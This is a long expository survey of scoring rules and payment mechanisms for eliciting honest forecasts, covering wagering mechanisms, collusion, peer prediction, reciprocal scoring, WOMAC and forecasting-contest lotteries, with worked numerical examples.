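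Chen and colleagues prove that any normal mechanism allows a sure gain if its payments change continuously with forecasts and nobody loses money when everyone agrees. An organizer could relax the last condition by charging people when they agree, but Chen and colleagues consider this impractical.

The forecaster who honestly said 50% also loses her $0.45, even if she reached that figure through her own research, because the payment rule cannot distinguish her from the newcomer.

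As with reference-relative scores, a forecaster can still make money by copying a better source. Suppose the mean in the example is 50%, while a market elsewhere has the correct forecast, 70%. A newcomer who copies that forecast and stakes $10 on it expects to earn 7.5 × 0.2² = $0.30. She gives the organizer useful information that she did not produce.

### Variations on the stake

Participants in both mechanisms usually risk little of what they stake. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018) proposes a lottery to raise the risk. Each participant receives tickets in proportion to what the original mechanism would have paid her, and the holder of the winning ticket takes the whole pot. Honest forecasts still earn the most on average because expected payments do not change. Giving the pot to whoever has the best score would instead distort the forecasts.

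The lottery based on weighted scores is listed as free of arbitrage, and strictly it is, since any participant may lose her stake. But the newcomer at 50% still profits on average. The original mechanism would have returned $10.45 of the $40 pot to her, a sure gain on her $10 stake, so the lottery gives her a 26.1% chance of winning the whole $40. A lottery based on the no-arbitrage mechanism would give her no expected gain.

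In the mechanisms so far, the designers treat the stakes as given. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, a preprint about pooling the forecasts of several language models, let participants choose their stakes and then use these as weights in the pooled forecast. They charge each participant a fee proportional to the square of her stake w, so that her payment is

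w × (her score − benchmark) − c × w².

The constant c sets the size of the fee. A participant who expects to beat the benchmark by A does best to stake A/(2c), or nothing if she expects no advantage. In one variant, the benchmark is the average of the other participants' scores, and a copier can again make a sure gain. In the other, the benchmark is the score of the other participants' pooled forecast. Someone who copies that forecast has no advantage and would lose c × w² by staking w, so her best stake is zero. A zero stake also gives her no weight in the pooled forecast, so copies don't dilute new information if copiers respond to the incentive.

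Like the no-arbitrage mechanism, the second variant gives up normality. Both can cost the organizer money, but never more than 1/(4c) if scores run from 0 to 1, however many people take part. A higher fee lowers this limit and discourages staking. Luo and colleagues tested the approach with four small language models and report that it predicted about as well as methods that train the weights centrally. They kept the models' forecasts fixed and trained only the stakes, so the experiments show that models can learn when they have an advantage but don't test whether a model free to change its forecasts would copy.

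### Groups that coordinate their reports

Even when a lone copier gains nothing, several participants can still agree on what to report. Chun and Shachter showed that participants who disagree can raise their combined payment by all reporting an average of their beliefs. This collusion works under every strictly proper score and under weighted-score wagering. Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a group maximizes its expected total payment only when every member is honest, but this is true only when the members share the same belief.

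Two participants can also save money by copying a third under the no-arbitrage mechanism. Suppose two participants believe the probability of an event is 20% and 80%, a third reports 50%, and everyone stakes $10. If the two report honestly, they lose $0.90 between them whatever happens. If both report 50% instead, all three match the mean of the others and nobody pays anything, so the pair save $0.90 for certain. The organizer then sees three identical reports and can't tell that the participants disagreed widely.

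Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent this. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a partial solution from 2020 by Freeman and colleagues. It works if no one may report a probability within a small distance ε of 0% or 100%. Its payments grow exponentially in 1/ε, and scaling them down leaves almost no reward for accuracy over most of the permitted range. Freeman and colleagues also found a solution for rules that are proper but not strictly proper.

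Neyman and Roughgarden then found a strictly proper rule that works without these restrictions. Let S be the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 − 2(1 − probability given to the actual outcome)². With n forecasters, each receives

S(her forecast) − (n − 1)² × S(mean of the others' forecasts) + α × (mean probability that the others gave to the actual outcome).

The constant α must be negative or at least 4(n − 1)² for a yes-or-no question. The rule is strictly proper because only the first term depends on the forecaster's own report.

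The factor (n − 1)² makes a group's total payment depend only on the sum of its members' reports. In the example with beliefs of 20% and 80% and an outsider at 50%, the pair's total is α − 3 whether they report honestly or both report 50%, so they gain nothing by averaging. The term with α ensures that any change in the sum of their reports reduces their total under at least one outcome.

This protection makes payments far more volatile. With ten forecasters, the rule multiplies the score of the others' mean by 81. For a mean of 70%, the multiplied score is about 66 if the event happens and about 2 if it does not. The forecaster's own score can vary by at most 2, so her payment depends mostly on other people's forecasts. A risk-neutral forecaster would not mind, but a cautious one might misreport to reduce her risk.

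The rule also prevents only sure gains. Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of a group who all believe 50% and agree to report 100%. They gain under one outcome and lose under the other, but expect to gain on average. Compared with reporting honestly, each expects to gain 1.5 points with three forecasters and 40 points with ten. Neyman and Roughgarden call this *expected arbitrage* and leave open whether any strictly proper rule prevents it.

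*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, a preprint, claims to answer this question with two randomized rules. Scoring Pairs is the random pairing mentioned earlier. Scoring Rings arranges the forecasters in a random circle and pays each one her quadratic score minus the score of the forecaster before her. Under both rules, the payments add up to zero, and a forecaster acting alone does best by reporting honestly.

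However, the proofs about groups cover only some cases. The Scoring Pairs proof considers only colluders who are paired with each other, and the Scoring Rings proof assumes that colluders sit next to each other. Suppose that two of four forecasters believe 20% and 80% and agree to report 50%. Scoring Pairs matches them with each other one time in three, and their total is then zero whatever they report. Otherwise it matches both with outsiders, and their combined score is 0.36 higher than if they had been honest, whether or not the event happens. Colluding therefore never lowers their total and raises it by 0.24 on average. In Scoring Rings the average gain is also 0.24, although the pair can lose under some seating orders.

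The random rules also do not stop a lone copier. Her payment, averaged over the draw, is the same as under an ordinary peer-relative score, so she still profits on average by reporting the others' mean.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson introduced a market maker based on the log score, as Agrawal, Delage and colleagues (2009), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design*, note. In this *market scoring rule*, participants take turns to change a public probability, the price. Each receives

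ln(new price of the actual outcome) − ln(old price of the actual outcome).

A trader who leaves the price unchanged earns zero. If she raises it from 50% to 70%, she gains 0.336 per unit of stake if the event happens and loses 0.511 if it does not. If the true probability is 70%, her expected gain is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082.

The score subtracted from each trader's payment cancels the score credited to the previous trader, so the organizer pays only for the movement from the opening price to the final one. If the opening price is 50%, she can lose at most ln 2, or about 0.693, per unit, however many people trade. If she instead paid everyone a separate log score plus a fee, every additional copier would cost her money.

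But paying people one after another affects when they want to report. If two traders have read the same news, the first to move the price collects the whole 0.082 and the second gets nothing, so both should hurry. If their information is complementary, they may both prefer to wait.

Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins and trade in a market on whether both landed heads. The opening price is 25%. Each will trade once, honestly, after learning what the other's trade reveals.

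| What Alice sees | Expected gain if she trades first | Expected gain if she trades second |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.144 | 0.347 |
| Tails | 0.288 | 0.347 |

If she trades second, she can infer what Bob's coin shows from his trade and move the price to 0% or 100%. Bob has the same reason to wait for her. If both wait, the price stays at 25% until just before the market closes, although together they know the answer.

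A trader who can trade more than once may also try to mislead others. Suppose that Alice knows the chance is 70% and the price is 50%. An honest trade has an expected gain of 0.082. If she first lowers the price to 30%, she expects to lose 0.257 on that trade. But if another trader mistakes this for real information and lowers the price further to 20%, she can then raise it to 70% for an expected gain of 0.583, leaving her 0.326 ahead. If an informed trader corrects the price before she returns, she is left with the loss. She therefore gains from bluffing only if others are likely to follow her and she expects to trade again before anyone corrects the price.

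Chen and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work in which traders misrepresent their information to profit later. Partly for this reason, they prefer one-shot mechanisms, as do Lambert and colleagues. A one-shot mechanism also collects everyone's forecast, whereas in a market, a trader who agrees with the price has little reason to trade and so leaves no record of her view.

### Paying more for research

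The market scoring rule pays the copier nothing, but it doesn't pay any more for research than an ordinary log score. Suppose an organizer pays $100 plus $100 times the log score. A forecaster who copies 50% when the chance is really 70% receives $30.70, while one who discovers the true chance and reports it expects $38.90. Under the market scoring rule, also at $100 per unit, the copier receives nothing and the researcher expects $8.20. Research adds $8.20 in both cases, so a forecaster whose research costs her $10 will not do it under either rule.

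The organizer can use the money she saves by not paying copiers to increase the stakes, as with reference-relative scores. She can also choose a different scoring rule, since some proper rules reward the same research much more than others.

In the earlier batch of questions, the crowd always says 70%, while research would show that half have a 90% chance and half a 50% chance. Every payment in this example must lie between $0 and $100. A payment of $100 × (1 − Brier score) gives the researcher only $4 more than the copier on average, as before. A payment of $100 times the zero-one score gives each of them $70 on average, because neither research result would move the researcher's forecast below 50%.

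A rule that tests whether she is above or below the crowd's 70% does much better:

- If she reports 70% or more, she receives $42.86 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.
- If she reports less than 70%, she receives $100 if the event does not happen and nothing otherwise.

A copier who believes 70% expects $30 from either option. A researcher expects $38.57 on the questions with a 90% chance and $50 on those with a 50% chance, for an average of $44.29. Research now earns her $14.29 more than copying, the largest difference possible for these questions under any proper rule within the payment limits.

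This rule is proper but not strictly proper, since a forecaster who believes 90% can report anything from 70% upwards without lowering their expected payment. The organizer can recover exact beliefs by calculating nine-tenths of the payment with this rule and one-tenth with the Brier score. An honest report then has a higher expected payment than any other, and research still earns $13.26.

The organizer has to know the reference before she sets the threshold, and must move the threshold if the reference changes. The best rule also depends on what research can reveal. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* studies the case of an expert who can keep gathering evidence, as in the earlier coin-flipping example. It develops an "incentivization index" to compare how precisely different rules encourage an expert to forecast, and derives the optimal rules under several measures of error. It also finds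 polynomial scoring rules that do almost as well.

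## Scoring rules that use other people's forecasts as the target

All the payment rules so far need a known outcome. Some outcomes are known too late to pay anyone, such as the number of people pandemics will kill in the next century. Others are never known, such as the number of deaths a policy would have prevented if a government had adopted it. Even when a question resolves on time, a single yes-or-no outcome is a noisy test of a probability. An organizer can instead score each person's report against other people's reports, but this encourages copying because she is paying people to match each other.

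### Paying for agreement

Suppose two buyers of the same product each answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it works well, and each receives $1 if their answers match. If both always say "yes", each collects $1 without trying the product, and no other strategy can earn more.

Honest answers earn much less. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product gives 85% of its buyers a good experience, and a poor one 45%. Two honest buyers both say "yes" 46.25% of the time and both say "no" 16.25% of the time, so each earns 62.5 cents on average.

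A reward for agreement can make lying the better choice even for a buyer who expects the other buyer to answer honestly. After a bad experience, she can work out that the other buyer still has a 54% chance of having had a good one, so she should say "yes". Miller and colleagues see the same danger on eBay, where someone who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller will still expect the next customer to be satisfied. A reward for agreement would lead her to hide her bad experience, even though reporting it would give other buyers new information.

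Economists call a set of strategies an *equilibrium* if nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. When people are paid for agreeing with each other, everyone always saying "yes" is an equilibrium, although the answers contain no information. Several methods make honesty an equilibrium too, but they usually don't eliminate the uninformative equilibria.

### Peer prediction

In *peer prediction*, the method that Miller and colleagues propose, the organizer turns each buyer's answer into a forecast of another buyer's answer and applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast. In the example, the other buyer has a 71% chance of saying "yes" if the first buyer's experience was good and a 54% chance if it was bad. With the log score, the payments are as follows:

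| Her answer | Other buyer says "yes" | Other buyer says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "No" | −0.62 | −0.77 |

If the other buyer is honest, a buyer with a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 from saying "no" and −0.76 from saying "yes". A buyer with a good experience expects −0.60 from "yes" and −0.67 from "no". Honesty is now an equilibrium because the organizer's forecast already reflects that most buyers are satisfied, so a buyer can do best by reporting a bad experience even if the next buyer probably had a good one.

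The organizer can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to cover the cost of trying the product. The multiplier may have to be large. In this example, a buyer who tries the product expects to score only 0.024 points more than one who says "yes" without trying it, so the organizer must pay more than $41 per point to cover a cost of $1.

The uninformative equilibrium still exists, and it gives buyers higher scores than honesty does. If both buyers always say "yes", each scores −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. A buyer who expects the other to say "yes" regardless would lower their own score by switching to "no".

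Peer prediction also requires the organizer and the buyers to share knowledge of how often good and poor products satisfy their buyers. Given the product's quality, the buyers' experiences must be independent of each other. Each buyer must answer before seeing the answer that the organizer will score her against, although she may see earlier ones. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each buyer against the next one to answer. Nobody answers after the last buyer, so the organizer can hide the last three answers until all are in, then score the first of the three against the second, the second against the third, and the third against the first.

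### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes the need for the organizer to know these frequencies. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

answer score = ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares).

A separate score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

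Suppose many people have bought a poor product and 55% of them had a bad experience. Those who had a bad experience predict that 46% of buyers will say "no", and those who had a good one predict 29%. The geometric mean of their predictions is about 37%, so "no" is surprisingly common and scores ln(0.55/0.37), or about 0.38. "Yes" scores about −0.30. A buyer who had a bad experience is 79% sure that the product is poor. Allowing for the chance that it is good, she expects to score 0.15 by saying "no" and −0.19 by saying "yes".

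If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone else will, "yes" is exactly as common as predicted and everyone scores zero. This is still an equilibrium if the organizer gives no credit for answers that almost nobody chose, but it no longer earns a higher average score than honesty. Honest respondents also average zero if the two scores have equal weight, and more than zero if the prediction score has less weight.

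The method needs a large group of respondents with the same prior beliefs, and the organizer must hide the answers until everyone has replied. Otherwise people could look for the surprisingly common answer and copy it. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method mainly by asking people whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. The scores heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented ones. This is evidence that the method discourages individual exaggeration, but respondents in such a survey have little opportunity to coordinate.

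### Subtracting chance agreement

In *multi-task* methods, the organizer asks the same buyers about several products. The organizer pays a buyer for agreeing with another buyer about the same product, and subtracts what she would have earned if the organizer had compared her answer about one product with the other buyer's answer about a different one.

If both buyers always say "yes", they agree every time on both the same product and different products, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest buyers agree 62.5% of the time on the same product and, by chance, 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time on different products, so they earn 0.08 on average. Always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, because neither buyer can earn anything if the other's answers never vary, but both earn less than they would by being honest. The organizer does not need to know the frequencies in advance, but the products must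 be similar enough that answers about one can be used to measure chance agreement about another.

The subtraction does not remove the gain from copying something that varies between products. Suppose a website displays a star rating for each product and half the ratings are high. If both buyers say "yes" whenever the rating is high, they always agree on the same product and agree half the time on different ones. They earn 0.5, six times as much as honest buyers. Forecasters could copy a displayed crowd median in the same way, so the organizer must prevent them from seeing such shared signals, or at least from relying on them.

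### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler method for questions that will never resolve. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

They acknowledge that several equilibria are possible. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and share a prize only if all three give the same number. It is an equilibrium for all of them to say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and believe that hard work leads everyone to the same number, only the third remains an equilibrium. But this argument depends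 on the prize requiring unanimity. If the target is the median of a team of twelve, and eleven of them rely on a quick search, one hard worker barely affects it.

Public information causes a further problem, even if everyone works hard. Suppose that a published estimate is 100,000 deaths and that each forecaster's own independent research is just as reliable. One forecaster's research yields an estimate of 140,000, so she believes the number is 120,000. If the others honestly average the two sources, she expects their forecasts to lie halfway between 100,000 and the truth, at about 110,000, so that is her best report. But if the others make the same adjustment, she should expect them to average 105,000, and so on. The process ends only when everyone repeats the published 100,000. If forecasters care as much about the truth as about the prize, she would report about 113,000.

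The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this result because its forecasters have no public information, only independent signals of their own. Each forecaster's signal is then her best guess of both the truth and what others will say. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2014 model by Waggoner and Chen, in which paying two people for how close their answers are to each other elicits only what is common knowledge between them.

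Karger and colleagues propose having forecasters share what they find within large teams, so that private information becomes common. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who finds it can safely use it. This works for facts that others are likely to discover, but less well for an unusual judgement. The teams must still be independent, since two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the work. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

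An experiment in June 2021 tested reciprocal scoring on questions that later resolved. In it, 1,284 members of an online survey panel forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group by lottery. On a standardized measure of error where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a secondary measure that covered the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes, at −0.51 against −0.61.

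These results show that people can work as hard to match experts as to match an outcome. But the 17 superforecasters who provided the target were competing for accuracy prizes, so the experiment did not test whether forecasts remain accurate when everyone is scored against other people's forecasts.

### WOMAC

WOMAC, short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd", is a method for scoring forecasts on questions that resolve but have noisy outcomes. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed it for contests, where noise can let a weaker forecaster win by luck. *WOMAC* gives the example of an event with a 5% chance that happens anyway. A forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88, while one who said 40% gets a much better 0.36. If the most accurate of the other forecasters average 4%, WOMAC scores the two against that average instead of the outcome. Their penalties are then 0.0004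 and 0.13, which puts the better forecaster ahead.

To score one forecaster on one question, the organizer builds the reference in three steps:

1. She sets aside that forecaster's reports and the outcome of that question.
2. She uses the outcomes of the other questions to find the combination of the remaining forecasters that would have predicted best.
3. She applies this combination to their forecasts on the question she set aside.

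The penalty is the squared difference between the forecaster's report and the result, and the lowest total wins. Contests usually have more forecasters than questions, which makes it hard to estimate a weight for each person. The preferred version therefore takes a plain average of the forecasts from the most accurate few percent of the other participants.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in an idealized contest that scores forecasters against the true probability. The proof assumes that forecasters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, and that each forecaster's beliefs are symmetric around their own forecast. They also prove that a less noisy estimate of the truth gives the best forecaster a better chance of winning, if the estimate's errors are symmetric around the truth. Neither theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium under WOMAC itself,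 and Srinivasan and colleagues describe WOMAC's incentives as hard to analyse.

The preferred version still has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone reports 50% on every question, or repeats a displayed crowd median, the reference forecast for each question matches every report and all penalties are zero. In a large contest, anyone who departed from the pattern would score worse than the rest. The organizer therefore needs to hide the forecasts while the contest is open.

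Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on data from two forecasting contests. The 2023 prediction contest of the blog Astral Codex Ten provided 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions. From the second, a US intelligence research programme, they kept 304 active forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, scored everyone by WOMAC and by Brier score, and checked which score better predicted people's Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC predicted them better in both datasets, with a smaller advantage in the second. Averaging roughly the top 5% of forecasters gave the most accurate reference, but other cutoffs worked about as well, and so did samples of only 100 forecasters.

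WOMAC can therefore measure accuracy with fewer questions, but the tests don't show that it identifies people who add information. Someone who copies a good consensus will be close to the reference and will also earn good Brier scores later. Old records also can't show how people would behave if they knew WOMAC would determine the winner.

### Rewarding shared errors

A target built from forecasts contains the errors that the forecasters share. Suppose that the best peers average 4% on a question, but one forecaster correctly believes that the chance is 20%. Compared with copying the 4%, honestly reporting 20% improves her expected score by 0.0256 under the Brier score but worsens it by the same amount under WOMAC.

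Srinivasan and colleagues reply that WOMAC is unlikely to lead forecasters to simply predict their peers, because it selects those peers by their accuracy on real outcomes. Karger and colleagues also argue that people with strong records are well calibrated, so forecasters should not expect to gain by predicting their biases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

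These replies are more convincing about the errors of weak forecasters, which a good selection of peers removes, than about mistakes that skilled forecasters share. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of experienced forecasters to predict US Covid deaths that year and the effects of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83, although the teams had not communicated. But their pooled median for total deaths was 280,000, while the reported total was just under 379,000. Other projections at the time were similar, so reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error. It would still have penalized anyone who correctly predicted a higher total. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

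Agreement between independent teams is weak evidence of accuracy when they have read the same epidemiological models. An organizer can limit this problem by scoring forecasts against outcomes wherever they exist. This was possible for the 2020 total, which was known within months, but not for most of the policy questions, which no outcome could settle.

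## How reputation and prizes move forecasts toward or away from the crowd

Most of the payment rules discussed so far assume that a forecaster wants the highest expected score, but many forecasters have other goals. An economist at a bank wants clients to think she is well informed, and a contestant in a tournament wants to finish first. Concern for reputation tends to draw forecasts toward the consensus, while a single prize usually pushes them away from it. A contest organizer can restore honest reporting by awarding the prize through a lottery, but honestly reporting a copied forecast then becomes a good strategy again.

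### Looking well informed

A reputation for good forecasts can be very valuable. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, point out that several members of the US Federal Reserve Board, including Alan Greenspan, had earlier been successful economic forecasters. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, show why a forecaster who wants to protect her reputation might not make her forecasts as accurate as possible.

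In their model, all forecasters start from a *common prior*, which is what everyone believes on the basis of public information. Each also has a *private signal*, which is what her own research tells her. Suppose that public information points to economic growth of 2% next year and one forecaster's research points to 4%. Her honest forecast is a weighted average of the two:

honest forecast = (τ × signal + ν × prior mean)/(τ + ν).

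Here τ and ν are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the signal and the prior. If they are equal, her honest forecast is 3%.

Her clients already have the public information, so they want to know how good her research is. If they trust her to be honest, they can work out from a forecast of 3% that her research pointed to 4%, and a year later they will compare that 4% with actual growth. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects her research to look a point too high. She would look better if her clients thought it had pointed to 3%. She can give them that impression by reporting 2.5%, which is what she would honestly forecast if her research had pointed to 3%. Moving her forecast toward the crowd's in this way is herding, even though nobody is paying her to agree.

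Clients who understand this will infer a signal of 4% from a forecast of 2.5%. She would then have to report 2.25% to make her signal look like 3%, and they would learn to allow for that too. She therefore cannot credibly reveal her exact signal. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, she can credibly communicate only whether it was above or below the prior. Her forecasts are no longer shaded toward the consensus, but they are imprecise. In the growth example, an honest forecast would eliminate 50% of the variance in the outcome, while the direction of her signal alone eliminates about 32%.

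Forecasters have less incentive to shade their forecasts when public information is poor, because an honest forecast then lies close to their private signal. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

An older model by Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explains why people concerned about their reputations might follow each other's decisions. Managers decide one after another whether to invest. Able managers tend to receive similar signals, while the signals of less able managers are unrelated noise. A manager who contradicts her predecessor therefore looks less able, so she may copy the predecessor's decision even if her own signal leads her to think it is wrong. By contrast, each investor in the earlier example copies her predecessors because she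 believes they are probably right.

### Trying to finish first

Suppose ten forecasters compete for one prize for the best Brier score on a single question, with ties broken at random. Nine report 60%, which is the true chance. If the tenth also reports 60%, she has a 10% chance of winning. If she reports 61%, she has the best score whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning is 60%. The change worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

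Copying and honesty are therefore equally, and very, poor strategies under the single prize, since she also believes 60%. The others can reason in the same way. If they all move to 61%, she should report 62%, and so on up to 100%.

The most accurate forecaster in a competition may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice always loses, to Bob if the event happens and to Charlie if it does not.

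Lichtendahl and Winkler studied two forecasters who each receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating the other in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). Lichtendahl and Winkler found that both forecasters typically want to report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021).

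Even a small bonus for beating a rival can make exaggeration worthwhile. Suppose a forecaster believes 80% and expects her rival to say 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. If she is also paid $100 × (1 − Brier score), the exaggeration costs her $1.21 on average, so a bonus of just over $2 is enough to outweigh it.

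Real contestants do this, including Andrew Landgraf, who in 2017 won the annual contest to predict US college basketball results on Kaggle, a data science competition site. He told Kaggle that he had built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues object that such entries are not honest forecasts, and that contestants spend effort predicting each other that they could have spent predicting the games.

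In a large contest, the distortion can be milder. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a very large number of forecasters who predict a quantity such as growth, with the prize shared among those who get it exactly right. A forecaster's expected prize is proportional to

(probability that her forecast is exactly right) ÷ (number of rivals who would also be right).

Her honest forecast is the one most likely to be right. If she moves slightly further from the consensus, her chance of being right barely falls, but if she wins, she shares the prize with fewer people. In equilibrium, every forecaster therefore gives her own signal too much weight. In the growth example, the equilibrium weight is about 62% instead of the honest 50%, so the forecaster reports 3.24% instead of 3%.

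This exaggeration does less harm than the imprecision caused by concern for reputation. A reader who knows that every forecaster uses a weight of 62% can recover the original signal of 4% from a forecast of 3.24%. Exaggeration can even improve a simple average. If growth turns out to be 4%, many honest forecasts would average about 3%, because each gives half its weight to the same public information, while the exaggerated forecasts would average about 3.24%. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Lichtendahl and others that proves a similar result, but reply that better methods of combining forecasts can take advantage of honest reports.

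In these models, an observer can easily mistake honest forecasts for herding. If growth turns out to be 5%, honest forecasts in the example will average only 3.5%, halfway between the consensus and the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest looking instead at the correlation between forecasts and their errors (forecast minus outcome). This correlation is zero for honest forecasts, positive in the contest, where high forecasts tend to be too high, and negative if forecasters shift their forecasts toward the prior.

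### Contests with many questions

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) shows that the best forecaster can be dishonest even in a contest with many questions. People often assume that enough questions will make contestants honest, because luck then matters less.

In their example, each event has a chance of either 10% or 90%. One contestant knows which, while her rivals know nothing, so their honest forecast is always 50%. With a single question and one rival, she does best by exaggerating to 0% or 100%, and the rival does best by picking 0% or 100% at random. With 32 or more questions, if everyone else is roughly honest, she does better by hedging, reporting 70% when she believes 90% and 30% when she believes 10%. This is a form of herding, because it moves her halfway to her rivals'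 forecasts.

Hedging works because it reduces the variance of her score. An outcome is a surprise if she thought it had only a 10% chance. Her penalty for a surprise is 0.81 if she reports honestly and 0.49 if she hedges, while her rivals' penalty is 0.25 on every question. If she reports honestly, she beats them as long as fewer than 30% of the outcomes are surprises. Hedging raises that limit to 40%. It also worsens her expected score by 0.04 per question, but her lead is large enough for this not to matter. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a basketball team that is ahead and runs down the clock.

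The misreport is large, but the gain from it can be tiny. With 32 questions and rivals who always say 50%, her chance of losing is about 1 in 1,200 if she is honest and 1 in 180,000 if she hedges, so a contestant may not bother to hedge. Still, the example shows that adding questions does not by itself make honesty the best strategy.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will each be approximately truthful on every question under certain conditions:

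- Each is uncertain enough about the outcomes and her rival's forecasts. Specifically, the difference between their total scores has a standard deviation of at least 4 whatever she reports.
- This uncertainty is spread smoothly, so that a small change in her score does not cause a jump in her chance of winning.
- Each thinks that the contest is close, with her chance of winning roughly between 20% and 80%.

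The first condition requires many questions. If the difference in scores on a typical question has a standard deviation of 0.2, and questions are independent, the standard deviation of the total difference reaches 4 after 400 questions. But as questions accumulate, even a small difference in skill becomes decisive, and the third condition fails. The result therefore applies best to contests of moderate length between well-matched rivals. Halving the proven limit on misreporting takes about sixteen times as many questions.

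The proof covers only two contestants. With more, each has to beat the best of the others' scores, which is likely to be well above average. Monroe and colleagues expect even skilled contestants to exaggerate in that case, as winners of real contests have done. They suggest showing less on the leaderboard so that contestants do not know when they are far ahead or far behind.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

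Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that chooses its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly the best strategy. With one yes-or-no question and the other forecasts fixed, a report either always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it does not. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

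Their *Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism*, or ELF, instead gives each of n contestants a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − average score of the others).

The score can be any strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (p − y)². The contestants' chances of winning always add up to 1. Since a forecaster's chance rises linearly with her score, she maximizes it by reporting honestly. In the example with ten forecasters, moving from 60% to 61% now lowers her chance slightly, from 10% to 9.999%. Dividing each contestant's score by the sum of all scores would also make the chances add up to 1, but it would encourage misreporting, as dividing by a reference's score does.

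ELF turns a peer-relative score into a chance of winning a prize, so it preserves the copier's advantage. If three forecasters say 20%, 50% and 80%, a newcomer who copies the 50% forecast has a 26.5% chance of winning whether or not the event happens, which is more than her equal share of 25%. If she believes the probability is 60%, reporting that raises her expected chance to 26.75%. Under peer-relative payments, a cautious forecaster might still prefer the certain gain from copying. Under ELF, she either wins the prize or gets nothing, so only her overall chance of winning matters and caution gives her no reason to copy.

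Honesty is still a forecaster's best strategy even if she thinks her rivals know things she does not. Some wagering rules lack this property. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster's score counts for more when certain rivals give higher probabilities. Those rivals tend to give higher probabilities to events that happen, so a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance does best to report 84.3%.

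ELF's drawback is that the best forecaster rarely wins. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so in a contest with 100 people even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. In a version called I-ELF, the organizer holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, I-ELF almost always selects the most accurate forecaster. Honesty is strictly best if contestants believe that learning about one question would tell them nothing about the others. No method can reliably find the best forecaster if the questions are so closely related that they all resolve in the same way.

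Frongillo and colleagues wanted a method that needs fewer questions. They adapted *Follow the Regularized Leader*, a family of machine learning algorithms that favour the option with the best record but limit how sharply a small difference can affect the choice. In the version called multiplicative weights, each contestant's chance of winning is proportional to

exp(η × her total score).

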